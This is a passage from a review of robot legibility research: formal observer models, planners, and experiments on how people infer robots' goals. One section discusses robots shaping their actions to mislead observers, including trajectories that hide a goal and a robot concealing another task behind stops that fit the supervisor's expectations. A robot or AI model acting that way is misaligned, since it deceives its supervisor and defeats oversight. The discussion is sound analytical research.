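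They call a plan j-legible if all the observations together fit at most j of the listed goals. This definition covers only what the observer can conclude at the end. A robot that fitted the legs first and the seat last would also satisfy it, but a supervisor who wanted a table would discover the mistake late. When the observer already knows the goal, the same approach can be used to look for a plan whose observations fit only plans that closely resemble one another. The observer can then guess roughly what comes next without knowing which plan the robot is following.

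Kulkarni and colleagues demonstrated goal legibility on a Fetch, a wheeled robot with one arm, which added ingredients to a cup while a person watched. An unlabelled container of sugar was within the robot's reach. In the legible plan, the robot asked the person to pass the labelled sugar from another table, which drew the person's attention and gave the robot a container the person could identify. The request is a message, so the demonstration doesn't show that the robot's other actions would have been enough to make its goal clear.

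Such plans can take a long time to compute, and sometimes the planner finds none. The tests used five possible goals, and the planner only had to narrow them down to three. It took 14 seconds on average for storage tasks, 204 for stacking blocks and 383 for carrying objects between rooms. It failed on 3 of the 15 block problems and 1 of the 10 carrying problems. If every plan for reaching a goal produces observations that also fit the other goals, the robot can't make its goal clear through its actions, and the supervisor will need better sensors or a message.

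### Legible plans from existing planners

MacNally's and Kulkarni's groups both wrote special planners, but Persiani and Hellström use an existing one in *Probabilistic Plan Legibility with Off-the-shelf Planners*. The planner produces up to 200 different plans that achieve the true goal. Their program then rewrites each plan as the observer would see it, scores it and picks the best one.

To calculate the score, the program takes each possible goal and divides the least effort needed to reach it by the least effort needed if the plan must include the actions seen so far. The ratio is 1 if those actions are efficient for that goal, and lower if they are wasteful. In the storeroom, starting with shelf B gives 10/12, or 0.83, for restocking. If clearing normally takes 8 units of effort, and 14 with a needless trip to B, the ratio for clearing is 0.57. A higher ratio makes a goal more probable.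 The program measures how close the resulting beliefs are to certainty about the true goal, averages this over all the steps and subtracts a penalty for the plan's length.

The observer may understand the task differently from the robot. Persiani and Hellström describe a scout robot searching a building while a commander follows it on a map that shows no obstacles. The robot uses the commander's map to assess a route's legibility and its own map to assess the route's cost. In their example, the robot takes a route that leads away from the other rooms, even though it must cross obstacles that the commander can't see.

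They tested the method on ten problems in each of nine planning domains, with four possible goals in each problem. To simulate an observer who misses things, they removed from 0% to 80% of the actions and their details. The averages below are relative to the shortest plan, so a 2 in the last column means a plan twice as long.

| Plans considered | Penalty for length | Legibility score | Plan length |
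|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | None | 1.31 | 1.36 |
| 100 | None | 1.43 | 1.47 |
| 200 | None | 1.54 | 2.09 |
| 200 | Mild | 1.16 | 1.36 |
| 200 | Strong | 1.01 | 1.00 |

Increasing the number of plans from 100 to 200 improved legibility slightly but added a lot of length. With a strong penalty, the program in effect went back to the shortest plan.

The averages combine domains with very different results. With 200 plans, no penalty and an observer who saw everything, legibility rose by 43% in the kitchen tasks, with plans 26% longer. In the blocks domain, the legibility score rose to 2.44 times that of the most efficient plan, but the plans were about six times as long, partly because the robot could keep raising its score by repeating actions in a loop. In the intrusion-detection domain, legibility did not improve. Persiani and Hellström found it difficult to predict from the domain how much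 legibility a robot could gain, so a designer would have to test the particular task.

A legibility score of 1.54 compares the beliefs of a modelled observer, so it doesn't mean that people would be right 54% more often. Persiani and Hellström leave tests with people for later work. A supervisor would also have to wait longer for the job to finish, which hardly seems worthwhile in the blocks domain when a short message could name the word.

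### An observer who allows for something else

Like the motion formula, the planners described so far divide the observer's belief only among listed goals. In *A Bayesian Account of Measures of Interpretability in Human-AI Interaction*, Sreedharan, Kulkarni and colleagues (2020) describe a floor manager who watches an office robot and thinks it is fetching either coffee or mail. The robot can move only down, left or right and can't revisit a square. If it takes a long detour from which it can no longer reach the mail, the older calculation leaves coffee as the only possibility. But the manager may wonder whether the robot is going to empty the bin or has broken down.

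They therefore include the extra hypothesis for behaviour that nothing on the observer's list can explain. It gives every behaviour the same small probability, as if the robot were acting at random. All three kinds of behaviour in Chakraborti's taxonomy can then be defined using the same set of observer beliefs. A plan's explicability is the total probability of the listed explanations, and its legibility is the probability of the true one. Its predictability is the probability the observer gives to the rest of the robot's actual plan.

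The older explicability score is a special case of the new definitions, in which there is only one listed explanation and D is the difference in cost. Explicability then falls as that difference grows. Under the new definitions, an inexplicable plan can't be legible, because the probability of the true explanation is part of the total for all the listed ones. The true explanation could concern something other than a goal, such as whether the robot knows that the floor is wet.

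In the storeroom, suppose the technician gives restocking and clearing a probability of 0.45 each and something else 0.10. She is sure that a clearing robot would start at shelf A. Starting at B costs a restocking robot two units more, so under the exponential rule used for movements it would start at A with a probability of 0.88 and at B with 0.12. The storeroom has ten places where the robot could stop first, and "something else" gives each of them 0.10. If the robot goes to B, Bayes' rule gives restocking a probability of

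(0.45 × 0.12) / (0.45 × 0.12 + 0.45 × 0 + 0.10 × 0.10) = 0.054 / 0.064 ≈ 0.84.

The same calculation gives the other values:

| Explanation | Before the first stop | After stopping at A | After stopping at B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restocking | 0.45 | 0.46 | 0.84 |
| Clearing | 0.45 | 0.53 | 0 |
| Something else | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.16 |

If the robot is restocking, it makes its goal much clearer by going to B first. The technician's belief that it is restocking is then 0.84, compared with 0.46 if it goes to A first. But her belief that it is doing something else is also higher, at 0.16 instead of 0.01, so the plan is less explicable. Without that third explanation, she would be certain that the robot was restocking.

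A more wasteful detour would no longer help the technician recognise restocking. If starting at B took four extra units instead of two, a restocking robot would do it with a probability of only about 0.02. Seeing it go there would leave the technician's belief in restocking at 0.45, slightly less than if it had gone to A, and she would think it more likely that the robot was doing something else. Dragan and Srinivasa had to add a separate limit to stop a robot exaggerating its movements endlessly. Here, including "something else" as a possible explanation discourages exaggeration without a separate limit, though how soon depends on that explanation's starting probability. A technician who had seen the robot malfunction that morning might start with 0.30 for something else and 0.35 for each task. Even with the two-unit detour, a first stop at B would then raise her belief in restocking only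 to 0.58.

The second stop may settle the question. If the robot goes from B to A, as restocking requires, and the probability of that stop under "something else" is again 0.10, her belief in restocking rises to 0.98. If it goes to the window instead, neither task fits, and she has good reason to intervene. Chakraborti and colleagues note that an inexplicable beginning can become explicable as more actions follow, and the reverse. Stopping the robot at its first odd step may interrupt a sensible plan, but waiting for the next step leaves less time to prevent a mistake.

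Sreedharan and colleagues tested three consequences of their account on people recruited through Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. In the most relevant test, participants saw the beginning of one route and guessed the office robot's goal. Of the 31 who saw an efficient route to the coffee, 28 named the coffee. Of the 30 who saw a detour that ruled out the mail, 27 answered that the robot was fetching neither coffee nor mail. The older calculation would have failed to predict those 27 answers, because it treats the detour as strong evidence for coffee.

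The result may depend on how the researchers set up the scene. They mentioned that the robot might have other tasks, and put a plant and a bin on the map. People without these hints might believe the coffee explanation for longer, though a supervisor who knows that her robot sometimes fails probably doesn't need them.

Another test suggests that surprise depends on the alternatives a robot passes up, as well as on how far its plan is from the expected one. Twenty-two people rated how surprising a detour was on a scale from 0 to 10. The average was 8.2 when the map allowed more routes close to the direct one, and 7.6 when it allowed fewer. The difference is small (p = 0.04), but it fits the account, in which having many better routes leaves less probability for the detour.

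The remaining test compared a route that could lead to either the coffee or the mail with one that could lead only to the coffee. The average surprise ratings were 2.2 and 1.9 on a seven-point scale, and the researchers found no clear difference. With just over 30 people in each group, they could have missed a modest difference. If the result holds, a supervisor may find a robot's behaviour normal and still not know which task it is doing, so her lack of surprise is poor evidence that she can anticipate its next choice.

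### If the robot is shaping its actions to mislead

All these models can lead an observer to a false conclusion as easily as to a true one. Sreedharan, Kulkarni and colleagues (2021), in *A Unifying Bayesian Formulation of Measures of Interpretability in Human-AI Interaction*, point out that she can't tell from the behaviour itself whether her conclusion is true. Even well-meant explicable behaviour may leave a mistaken belief uncorrected. If the technician wrongly believes that the robot can't open doors, and it goes the long way round to match her expectations, she will go on believing it. Sreedharan and colleagues compare such behaviour to a white lie.

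When a robot has several observers, revealing its goal to some and hiding it from others can be scored with nearly the same formula. In *From Legible to Inscrutable Trajectories*, Yammanuru, Lusardi and colleagues (2026) give each simulated observer an area that it can see and a weight between −1 and 1. The weight is positive if the robot should reveal its goal to that observer and negative if it should hide the goal. The legibility score is Dragan and Srinivasa's weighted average of belief in the true goal, p. The score for hiding replaces p with 1 − p, so the two scores always add up to 1, and any movement that improves one worsens the other by the same amount.

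An observer's limited view can affect which path is most legible, even when the robot has nothing to hide. In a simulation with one friendly observer who could see only part of the floor, the path most legible to an observer with a full view mostly stayed outside the visible part and scored 0.33. A straight path scored 0.44, and a path planned for the observer's actual view scored 0.45. When a friendly observer and an unfriendly one could see the same area, the robot had to compromise, and the friendly observer learned less than from a straight path. Yammanuru and colleagues used a fixed observer model and no human participants. They expect real observers would learn to recognise a misleading movement if the robot repeated it.

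The technician's figure of 0.84 for restocking therefore depends on an unstated assumption that the robot isn't choosing its stops to mislead her. Allowing for "something else" as a possible task gives her little protection, because a robot hiding another task would choose stops that fit a task on her list. To rule out deception, she needs information from outside the robot's behaviour, such as what the designers set the planner to maximise.

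## Experiments in which people only watch

Formal models of legibility calculate what an observer should believe. The easiest way to check them is to show people videos of a robot and ask what it is about to do. Cohen and colleagues did this with 210 people, who each watched ten clips of a four-legged robot.

Experiments like this can show whether people draw the right conclusion from a movement, and how soon. But the conditions are very favourable, because participants have nothing else to do, know that a question is coming, and usually choose between two or three listed goals. A technician on a night shift has other work and may have no list. Participants also don't have to act on their guesses, so these experiments can't show whether guessing sooner would help a supervisor stop the robot in time.

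### Guessing the goal of an exaggerated reach

Dragan and Srinivasa recruited 432 people through Mechanical Turk to test their formulas for predictable and legible motion. Each video showed a dot on a screen, a two-armed robot called HERB or a human reaching for one of two objects that stood close together. The dot, the robot and the human each made the reach in two ways, one with a higher predictability score and the other with a higher legibility score. To remove other clues, the researchers gave HERB the same timing, elbow position and finger movements in both reaches, and they cropped out the human's head so that viewers couldn't follow the eyes.

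In the legibility test, each participant watched one slowed-down video and stopped it as soon as they thought they knew the goal. A wrong answer scored 0, and a right answer scored more the earlier it came. Participants scored an average of 6.75 on the legible movements and 5.73 on the predictable ones, while random guesses at random times would have scored 2.5. People recognised the goal sooner from the legible movements, as the model predicts. But the type of movement accounted for only about 2% of the variation in scores (an eta squared of 0.02), so a given supervisor might not notice the benefit.

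The effect may be small partly because the two movements had similar legibility scores by the model's measure. HERB's legible reach scored 0.67, and its predictable reach scored 0.63. The benefit was also weaker for the human than for the dot or HERB. People who watched the human answered accurately but late. Dragan and Srinivasa suggest that people have such firm expectations of human movement that even a slightly odd reach makes them hesitate.

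To test predictability, other participants were told the goal in advance, drew the path they expected, then watched the reach and rated how well it matched on a seven-point scale. The predictable reach scored 0.8 points higher on average, again a small effect. It scored higher for the dot and the human, but HERB's legible reach matched people's expectations at least as well as the one meant to be predictable.

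To find out why, the researchers asked five more people how they thought HERB would reach, and got five different answers:

- The hand would come in from the side, because it was big enough to knock over the other object.
- It would come in from the side because a robot would be more careful than a person.
- The arm was too stiff for a natural reach and would move one joint at a time.
- The hand would grasp the bottle from above.
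- The robot would push against the other object to help it grasp the bottle.

Five people are too few to show how common each idea is. But if expectations differ this much, no single cost function will make HERB predictable to everyone. The answers also depend on what people think HERB can do, so a supervisor who knows the arm's limits might expect something that none of the five expected.

Exaggeration can even make guesses worse. Kebüde, Eteke and colleagues (2018), in *Communicative Cues for Reach-to-Grasp Motions*, first studied how 14 people reached for one of two bottles. When asked to make their target clear through movement alone, the participants took about 750 milliseconds instead of 650, opened their hands earlier in the movement and often changed their grip, for example by taking the farther bottle from above. They seldom bent their path enough for the camera to show it.

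The researchers then gave these cues to a simulated arm. Thirty people watched 96 videos each and stopped each one when they were sure of the target. The score was the fraction of the video that had played before a correct guess, or 1 for a wrong guess, so lower scores were better.

| Change to the robot's movement | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 0.533 |
| Exaggerated path | 0.629 |
| Slower movement | 0.504 |
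| Different grasp | 0.515 |
| Exaggerated path and different grasp | 0.493 |
| Slower movement and different grasp | 0.460 |
| All of these, with the hand opening earlier | 0.444 |

Kebüde and colleagues suspect that exaggeration did badly because participants saw the arm from only one angle, on a flat screen with little sense of depth, and because the arm always exaggerated sideways. Nikolaidis and colleagues' planner addresses this problem by adapting the path to the observer's view. Kebüde and colleagues also modelled the exaggerated path on one participant's reach instead of optimising it with Dragan and Srinivasa's formula. The result is therefore stronger evidence against a rule such as "always swing wide" than against the formula.

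A slower reach can score better even if people need just as many seconds to guess, because the score is a fraction of the video. A supervisor would still have more time left before the hand arrived, but the robot would take longer over every reach.

### How much exaggeration people accept

Dragan and Srinivasa ran a second online study to test the trust region, their limit on how inefficient a legible path may be. The dot took either the direct path or one of six paths whose limits doubled from 10 to 320. They recruited 320 people and obtained 297 usable responses. Each person watched a 28-second video of one path and stopped it when they knew the goal.

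The path mattered much more this time, accounting for about 20% of the variation in scores. Every path with a limit of 20 or more did better than the direct one. The average score was highest at a limit of 40. Dragan and Srinivasa expected it to fall at higher limits but found no significant fall.

The individual answers suggested that the score was incomplete. With the loosest limit, most people stopped the video almost at once, presumably because of the first big swerve, while others waited until the dot had nearly arrived. The score used only these stopping times, so it could not show whether the middle of the movement had confused anyone.

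In a follow-up, 90 people watched the first half of a path before answering. They named the goal, rated their confidence and rated how strongly they believed the dot was heading for neither object. Confidence, with wrong answers counted against it, was higher at a limit of 40 than for the direct path or at a limit of 320. People who saw the most extreme path also believed much more strongly that the dot was heading for neither object.

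This is direct evidence for the "something else" explanation that Sreedharan and colleagues later added to the observer model. A supervisor who reached the same conclusion might stop a robot that was doing its job. Extreme paths probably looked more informative in the experiment than they would be at work, because people had 28 seconds to think about a movement that a real robot might finish in two or three.

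### How well the formulas match people's guesses

Researchers usually test a new way of generating legible motion against one alternative, on a path that their own method has chosen, so it is hard to tell which of several methods describes people best. Wallkotter, Chetouani and Castellano (2022), in *A new approach to evaluating legibility*, instead applied ten scoring methods from six earlier papers to the same set of movements.

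Researchers filmed a real robot arm making eight reaches, each towards one of three coloured objects. They designed the reaches by hand and made one deliberately confusing. Each of the 640 participants watched one reach in four clips, which showed the first 25%, 50% and 75% of the movement and then all of it, and guessed the target after each clip. The researchers then compared the proportion of correct guesses for each clip with the score each method gave that clip.

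The methods agreed only moderately with people. Rank correlations were mostly around 0.5 in size, where 1 would mean that a method put the clips in the same order as people did and 0 that the orders were unrelated. Even these figures may overstate how well the methods work. Clips that show more of a reach are usually easier, so a method could do fairly well just by giving a higher score as the hand got closer to the object, even if it couldn't tell a clear reach from an unclear one at the same stage.

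The methods designed for robots that learn from rewards had negative correlations. They deduct points for longer movements, but people found the longer clips easier. The method that matched most closely calculates its score from people's own guesses, so it hardly counts as a prediction. Of the other methods, Wallkotter and colleagues recommend one based on the direction of the hand's movement. They did not adjust any of the methods to their scene, though doing so might have improved the results.

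As intended, the confusing reach tended to make people choose the wrong object at first. They made the same mistake with another reach that the researchers had not designed to confuse them. With a third reach, their guesses were unexpectedly poor at the halfway point. Seeing more of a movement therefore doesn't always improve an observer's guess, and a supervisor who acts on her first impression may stop the robot because she has misjudged which object it is reaching for.

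A second test examined the effect of viewing angle by showing 102 people the first half of two simulated reaches, with four possible targets, from one of three angles. The angle affected how often people identified the target correctly, but most of the scoring methods ignore it. Dragan and Srinivasa's formula also rated the straight reach as more legible, whereas people found the other one clearer. Nikolaidis and colleagues' version accounts for the angle but makes the same error because it uses the same formula. A test of only two reaches is too small to rule out either method, but it suggests that designers should try a robot's movements on people before relying on a legibility score.

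### What people infer without a list of goals

People who describe a robot in their own words can make mistakes that a multiple-choice question would hide. In *Can You See How I Learn?*, Hilpert, Hou and colleagues (2026) asked people to describe robots that were still learning their tasks. The robots used reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and gradually favours those that lead to higher numerical rewards.

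The researchers first interviewed nine people as they watched a simulated character learn to cross a frozen lake. They then ran an online study in which 34 people watched two simulated robots, one cleaning a room without breaking the vases and the other pushing a box of medicine across a table. Each robot appeared in three clips, from early, middle and late in its training. The 34 participants gave 816 written answers, which the researchers divided into 1,105 statements about the robots' goals, knowledge, decisions and ways of learning.

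People judged the robots' progress quite well. Their estimates of how much each robot had learned rose over the three clips. They also noticed that the cleaning robot learned faster at first and that the other robot did better later, which matched the rewards the robots were earning.

They were less reliable at identifying what caused the progress. Their main error was to explain the robots' behaviour as they would a person's. One interviewee thought that the character on the lake wanted to reach the exit as safely as possible, although safety was not part of its reward. An online participant believed that the cleaning robot had divided the room into quarters and worked through them in order. The robot's program kept a table of how well each move had worked in each situation, and had no strategy of dividing the room.

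A supervisor could easily make this mistake if she sees the cleaning robot avoid a vase on every run. She may conclude that it knows vases break, when it may have learned only which moves earn reward on which squares. She would predict its route correctly until somebody moved the vase, and then the robot might drive straight into it.

The study doesn't show how common such errors are, because Hilpert and colleagues sorted the statements by topic and did not mark them as right or wrong. Their questions may also have encouraged some of the errors. They asked the interviewees what was going on in the character's "brain", and asked the online participants what knowledge the robot had and how it made decisions. People who watched without these prompts might not have thought about the robot's knowledge at all.

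People watching a group of robots can draw conclusions from its spacing and shape as well as from each robot's path. In *Generating Legible and Glanceable Swarm Robot Motion*, Kim and Follmer (2021) designed group movements that use the robots' paths, collective behaviour and density to draw attention to their goal, and tested them online. *Reality and Perceptual Gaps in Expressive Swarm Robotics* (Imran, Abdalwhab and colleagues, 2026) describes their work as suggesting that the group's behaviour can be more informative than the individual paths.

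Imran and colleagues studied audiences at public performances by three robot swarms in Montreal: tabletop robots 2 cm across, caged flying robots of about 30 cm, and human-sized wheeled robots with arms. All three swarms ran the same code for three of their behaviours. After one of three performances, 54 people rated each swarm and described what it brought to mind and what it seemed to communicate.

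The audience found the tabletop robots' movements more meaningful, with odds of a higher rating about four times those for either of the larger swarms. The tabletop robots' odds of a higher hostility rating were about a seventh of those for the flying robots and a ninth of those for the human-sized ones. People compared the tabletop robots to ants or cells and thought they were helping one another. They compared the human-sized robots to dancers and swans, but also to aggressive machines, and some thought these robots were trying to dominate the human performers.

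The rules behind the movements were much simpler than these descriptions. In one of the shared behaviours, each robot moves forward, turning one way if it detects another robot ahead and the other way if it doesn't, which eventually makes the group circle. A supervisor who saw teamwork in the circling might expect the robots to help one that had broken down, but that rule wouldn't make them do so.

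Imran and colleagues did not ask people to identify a goal, so the ratings can't show whether they anticipated the robots correctly. The ratings also can't show that size alone made the larger robots seem hostile, because the swarms differed in sound, costume and staging, and the tabletop robots performed nine behaviours that the others did not. Even the code they shared produced different movements. One cycle of spreading out and gathering took 7.6 seconds for the human-sized robots and 26.9 seconds for the flying ones, because the program counted control steps instead of seconds.

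### Whether people learn to predict a robot

A supervisor will normally have watched her robot for weeks, whereas most participants in these studies have never seen theirs before. Dragan and Srinivasa tested how much practice helps in *Familiarization to Robot Motion*. They showed 25 people the robot HERB reaching for a bottle at 13 places on a table and told them to try to learn how it moves.

Before and after this training, the participants imagined how HERB would reach in six situations. For each situation, they then watched videos of three different movements and chose the one they had expected, or answered that they had expected none of them. The movements differed by at least 20 cm at the hand or elbow, so confusing them could be unsafe for a person standing beside the robot.

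The proportion of correct choices rose from 62% to 77% after training, where choosing a video at random would give 33%. It reached 84% for bottle positions used in training but did not improve for two new positions at the limits of the task, which suggests that people had learned particular reaches better than a general rule. Dragan and Srinivasa note that the first test may have shown participants what to look for, so the real benefit of training could be smaller.

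Practice helped less when HERB moved unnaturally. The researchers changed its cost function so that it used its shoulder more and its wrist less, the opposite of what people do when they reach. With training, the accuracy of another 24 people rose from 34% to 48%. When the videos also included the more natural reach, people chose it 48% of the time after training and chose the reach HERB would really make 43% of the time. Accuracy did not improve further when the number of training examples rose from 13 to 21 or 29, and it was lowest with 29.

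These people trained for less than an hour on videos and could not ask why the robot moved as it did. A supervisor with months of experience might do better. But the results give little reason to expect that people will get used to a movement just because they see it often, so designers still need to choose movements that people find natural.

Dragan and Srinivasa also tested whether training affected how people behaved near the real robot. They asked 16 people to stand as close to HERB as they could while still feeling sure that its reaching arm would not hit them. After watching the training videos, people stood about 19 cm closer on average. The study had no untrained comparison group, so some of them may have moved closer simply because it was their second try.

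After training, the participants' average distance was close to the true safe distance, but eight of the 16 stood too close. Dragan and Srinivasa suggest that less predictable movement might sometimes be safer, because it could stop people from trusting a robot too much.

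## Experiments in which people work beside the robot

A person who works beside a robot has to act on her guess about its goal. She may fall behind if she guesses late, or fetch the wrong thing or step into the robot's path if she guesses wrong. Experiments with such partners can therefore show whether understanding a robot sooner improves the work, unlike experiments in which people only watch videos of the same motions. Unlike a supervisor, though, the partner is busy with her own part of the task and usually cannot stop the robot.

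### Making tea with a robot

In *Effects of Robot Motion on Human-Robot Collaboration* (2015), Dragan, Bauman and colleagues set up a mock café in which a two-armed robot fetched cups and a person gathered the ingredients for tea. Each cup had its own colour, and the ingredients were in colour-coded bins, so the person could not start until they knew which cup the robot was reaching for.

Each round had four orders. Participants knew that the robot would take the two front cups first and then the two at the back, so they had to guess only on the first and third orders. The front cups stood far apart, so an ordinary reach soon made the target clear. The back cups were closer together and farther from the robot, so the third order was the main test of whether the robot's motion showed which cup it would take.

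The robot made predictable, legible and functional reaches, all lasting the same time. The predictable and legible reaches came from the formulas that Dragan and Srinivasa had already tested on video. The functional reaches only had to get to the cup without hitting anything, which is all that many motion planners are designed to do. Such planners try random arm positions and connect those that avoid collisions, so the path can be roundabout. The researchers generated several functional reaches for each cup and deliberately used the least legible one, so their results for functional motion describe a bad case rather than a typical one.

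Eighteen people worked with all three kinds of motion, after a practice round in which the robot moved predictably. The researchers timed how long each person took to name the right colour or reach for the right ingredients. On the ambiguous order, people took 33% less time with legible motion than with predictable motion (p = 0.01), and 17 of the 18 were quicker with legible motion. They took much longer with functional motion than with either of the others. On the first order, where the cups stood far apart, legible motion gave no advantage over predictable motion.

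The earlier guesses did not clearly get the tea made sooner, as the total time for the ambiguous order did not differ significantly between legible and predictable motion (p = 0.27). In the video recordings, some people identified the cup early but then hesitated and looked back at the robot to check. Even so, 15 of the 18 participants finished sooner with legible motion. A split at least that uneven would occur less than 1% of the time if the two motions were equally fast, so legible motion may have saved a little time that the comparison of averages did not detect. A supervisor may likewise guess a robot's goal well before she trusts the guess enough to press a button.

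One man noticed that the cups came in the same order every round, so he did not need the robot's motion. By his third round he knew the answer almost at once, even though the robot was using the functional motion, the most misleading in the experiment.

Twelve of the 18 people preferred the legible motion, but their explanations were not always reliable. Dragan and colleagues had expected participants to rate the efficient reach as closer to what they would have predicted, but they tended to rate the legible reach higher on this too. Some recalled the efficient reach as going towards the wrong cup at first, which it had not done. The researchers concluded that people rationalise, coming to believe they had expected a movement because it was easy to work with. In an online follow-up, 16 people imagined the robot's reach and then watched both versions, without having to guess the goal. They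 chose the efficient reach as the one they had expected about 70% of the time.

If a company asks its operators whether a robot moves as they expect, their answers may therefore reflect how easy the robot is to work with rather than how predictable its movements are.

People also read intentions into the functional motion, although its odd shape came from random sampling. Some thought the robot was searching for a cup, and one said it had tricked them. Most participants still kept working while the arm was moving. Their main complaint was that the robot was hard to coordinate with. Dragan and colleagues suggest that the laboratory setting may have made participants trust the robot too much.

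### When speed is not what people want

A similar experiment gave a weaker result. Chang, Gutierrez and colleagues, in *Effects of Integrated Intent Recognition and Communication on Human-Robot Collaboration* (2018), had each of 18 students work with a robot to empty cups into one of two bins. The robot chose the bin, and the student had to infer the choice from the movement of its arm and use the same one. Students rated the teamwork and the robot's abilities higher when it moved legibly, but the evidence that this affected how soon they moved towards a bin was inconclusive (p < 0.09).

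Many of the students timed their pouring to coincide with the robot's rather than trying to be quick, apparently because this felt like good teamwork. Chang and colleagues stopped timing when the student's cup started to move, so a student who knew the right bin but waited for the robot was recorded as slow to understand. In the tea study, people could also stop the timer by naming the colour.

Researchers often call what these students wanted fluency, meaning how well the partners' activities fit together. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) follows the researcher Guy Hoffman in distinguishing fluency from efficiency. Understanding early what the robot will do may improve one without the other. This early understanding probably matters most when the robot won't wait, and *Movement Information from a Robotic Effector Influences Human Performance During Object Handovers* (2025) proposes testing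 this by having a robot arm spend less time at the handover point before it leaves.

### Passing a robot in a hallway

Pedestrians seldom need to know where a robot is finally going. They need to know on which side it will pass them. *Intent Representation and Human Distraction Modulate the Effects of Legible Robot Motion* reports two experiments on which of these a robot should make clear. In the first, 45 people walked back and forth along a hallway 2 metres wide, putting stickers on a pad at each end, while a wheeled robot kept coming the other way. Each person met five versions of the robot:

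- The destination version moved so as to show which end of the hallway it was heading for.
- The fixed-side version signalled a passing side that the researchers had picked at random.
- The adaptive-side version predicted which side the person would take and signalled the other one.
- The social-momentum version exaggerated whichever way of passing was already emerging from both partners' movements.
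- The plain version only avoided collisions and made progress towards its end of the hallway.

The researchers asked people how competent each robot seemed. For each encounter, they also calculated how long before their closest approach the person and the robot were on courses that would keep them at least 0.8 metres apart, and how much of the avoiding the robot did.

| Version | Competence (out of 9) | Safe courses settled before closest point | Robot's share of avoidance |
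|---|---|---|---|
| Social momentum | 5.75 | 1.63 s | 23% |
| Adaptive side | 5.66 | 1.16 s | 19% |
| Fixed side | 5.05 | 1.22 s | 18% |
| Plain | 5.05 | 0.28 s | 14% |
| Destination | 4.62 | 0.08 s | 9% |

Showing the destination worked no better than showing nothing, because a clear goal did not tell people what they needed to know. The efficient path along a hallway is already the most legible path to its end, so this robot had no reason to move aside. People complained that it took the path they were on.

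People changed speed less abruptly with all three versions that signalled a side. Local custom does not fully explain this. In most encounters the robot and the person passed on the customary side, but the fixed-side robot did so only 51% of the time and still did better than the plain and destination versions. Its weakness was that it ignored what the other person was doing, and one participant said it "didn't adapt to my walking style".

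It is less certain that people understood the robot sooner. When the researchers asked whether they could quickly tell where it wanted to go, the answers did not differ between versions. The question's wording may partly explain this, since the robot's destination was never in doubt. The settling times seem to be stronger evidence, but the researchers chose that measure after the experiment, and it depends on the robot's course as well as the person's. A robot that moved aside early could therefore score well even if the person had not understood its plan.

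### People with something else on their minds

In the second experiment, another 45 people did the same job while listening to a spoken passage and answering questions about it on a phone. They met only the social-momentum, adaptive-side and plain robots. On a 21-point scale, they rated mental demand at 8.6 on average, compared with 4.1 for the undistracted group, and they walked more slowly.

Legible motion helped distracted people. They and the robot settled on safe courses 2.35 seconds before their closest point with social momentum, 1.78 seconds before it with the adaptive side, and 0.81 seconds before it with the plain robot. They also walked more smoothly beside the social-momentum robot than beside the plain one. The researchers had expected legible motion to help distracted people more than attentive ones, but they did not detect a larger benefit.

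Distracted people gave all three robots similar ratings, unlike people in the first experiment. They may have responded to the clearer movement without noticing that it was clearer. But this difference between the experiments deserves little weight, because the study, despite its title, found no evidence in direct tests that distraction changed the effect of any version on any measure, including the ratings.

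The result is encouraging for robots that meet people looking at their phones, though the distraction was fairly mild (91% of participants answered every question correctly) and the robot moved at only a third of a metre per second. It is weaker evidence about supervisors, because a supervisor who glances up from a report has to work out what the robot is going to do, while a pedestrian can walk into the space a robot leaves when it moves aside and hardly think about its intentions.

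The robot's observer model can represent inattention by dividing every cost by a number that is higher for distracted people. Suppose the robot's movement makes the cost of one passing side two units lower than that of the other. With a divisor of 1, the modelled pedestrian assigns that side a probability of 0.88. With a divisor of 4, the probability falls to 0.62. The robot does not yet estimate this number for the person in front of it, which the researchers leave to later work.

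### Carrying an object together

Sometimes the robot has no settled plan to show. Two people carrying a sofa past a pillar, for example, can pass it on either side as long as they both choose the same one. Yang and Mavrogiannis (2025) studied this kind of situation in *Implicit Communication in Human-Robot Collaborative Transport*. Each of 24 people held one end of a light stick, about 90 cm long, while a wheeled robot held the other. An obstacle stood in the middle of the floor between them and their goal.

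The robot used both partners' movements to estimate the probability that they would pass on the left or the right. It then calculated the uncertainty that remained, using a standard measure called entropy:

H = −Σ P(side) × log P(side).

With natural logarithms, H is 0.69 when both sides are equally likely and 0.33 when one has a probability of 0.9. The planner penalised this uncertainty, as well as closeness to the obstacle and distance from the goal. It therefore favoured movements that resolved the uncertainty early, in favour of whichever side the person's own movements were making more likely. In a legible reach, by contrast, the robot reveals a goal that it has already chosen.

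Each person made three attempts with this planner, three with the same planner without the uncertainty cost, and three with a planner that had learned from human demonstrations. The pairs succeeded in 98.6% of attempts with the first planner, 88.9% with the second and 51.4% with the third. With the second and third planners, the robot often drove straight at the obstacle and then tried to pass it on the opposite side from the person. With the first, it took a wider path from early on.

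Successful attempts took about as long with the uncertainty cost (28.5 seconds) as without it (28.9 seconds). The learned planner took 25 seconds when it succeeded, but it succeeded only about half the time. Early agreement helped in this task by reducing the number of failed attempts, which a study that measured only speed would have missed.

People rated the communicating robot 5.73 out of 7 for fluency, compared with 4.64 and 3.67 for the others. Before asking for these ratings, the researchers told participants how often they had succeeded, so people may partly have been rating their results. Yang and Mavrogiannis also report that uncertainty fell faster with their planner, but this is the model's uncertainty, which the planner was built to reduce. They did not ask participants which side they expected. Several participants were unsure how to communicate with the robot, or whether it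 was taking notice of them.

### Showing what the robot believes its user wants

Liu and colleagues, whose joystick-steered arm moves to show which object it has inferred the user wants, also tested whether people understood it. Twenty people steered a dot on a screen towards one of two targets that lay in almost the same direction. The program paused when the dot was halfway there and asked whether the robot had understood them and which target it had inferred. With ordinary assistance, participants identified the inferred target in 54% of trials, hardly better than guessing. This rose to 96% with a moderate weight on legibility and 99% with twice that weight.

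People found the strongest version the most intuitive, but they rated it no higher as a collaborator than the moderate version, with both at about 7 out of 10. Some described the strongest version as too assertive.

In the test with a real robot arm, 15 people used 27% less joystick effort when the assistance was legible. The system divides control between the user and the robot according to the robot's confidence and its distance from the inferred goal. The user's share falls from 60% to as little as 20% as the arm nears the goal, and if the user releases the joystick, the robot finishes the reach alone. The lower effort suggests that people recognised when they could leave the work to the robot.

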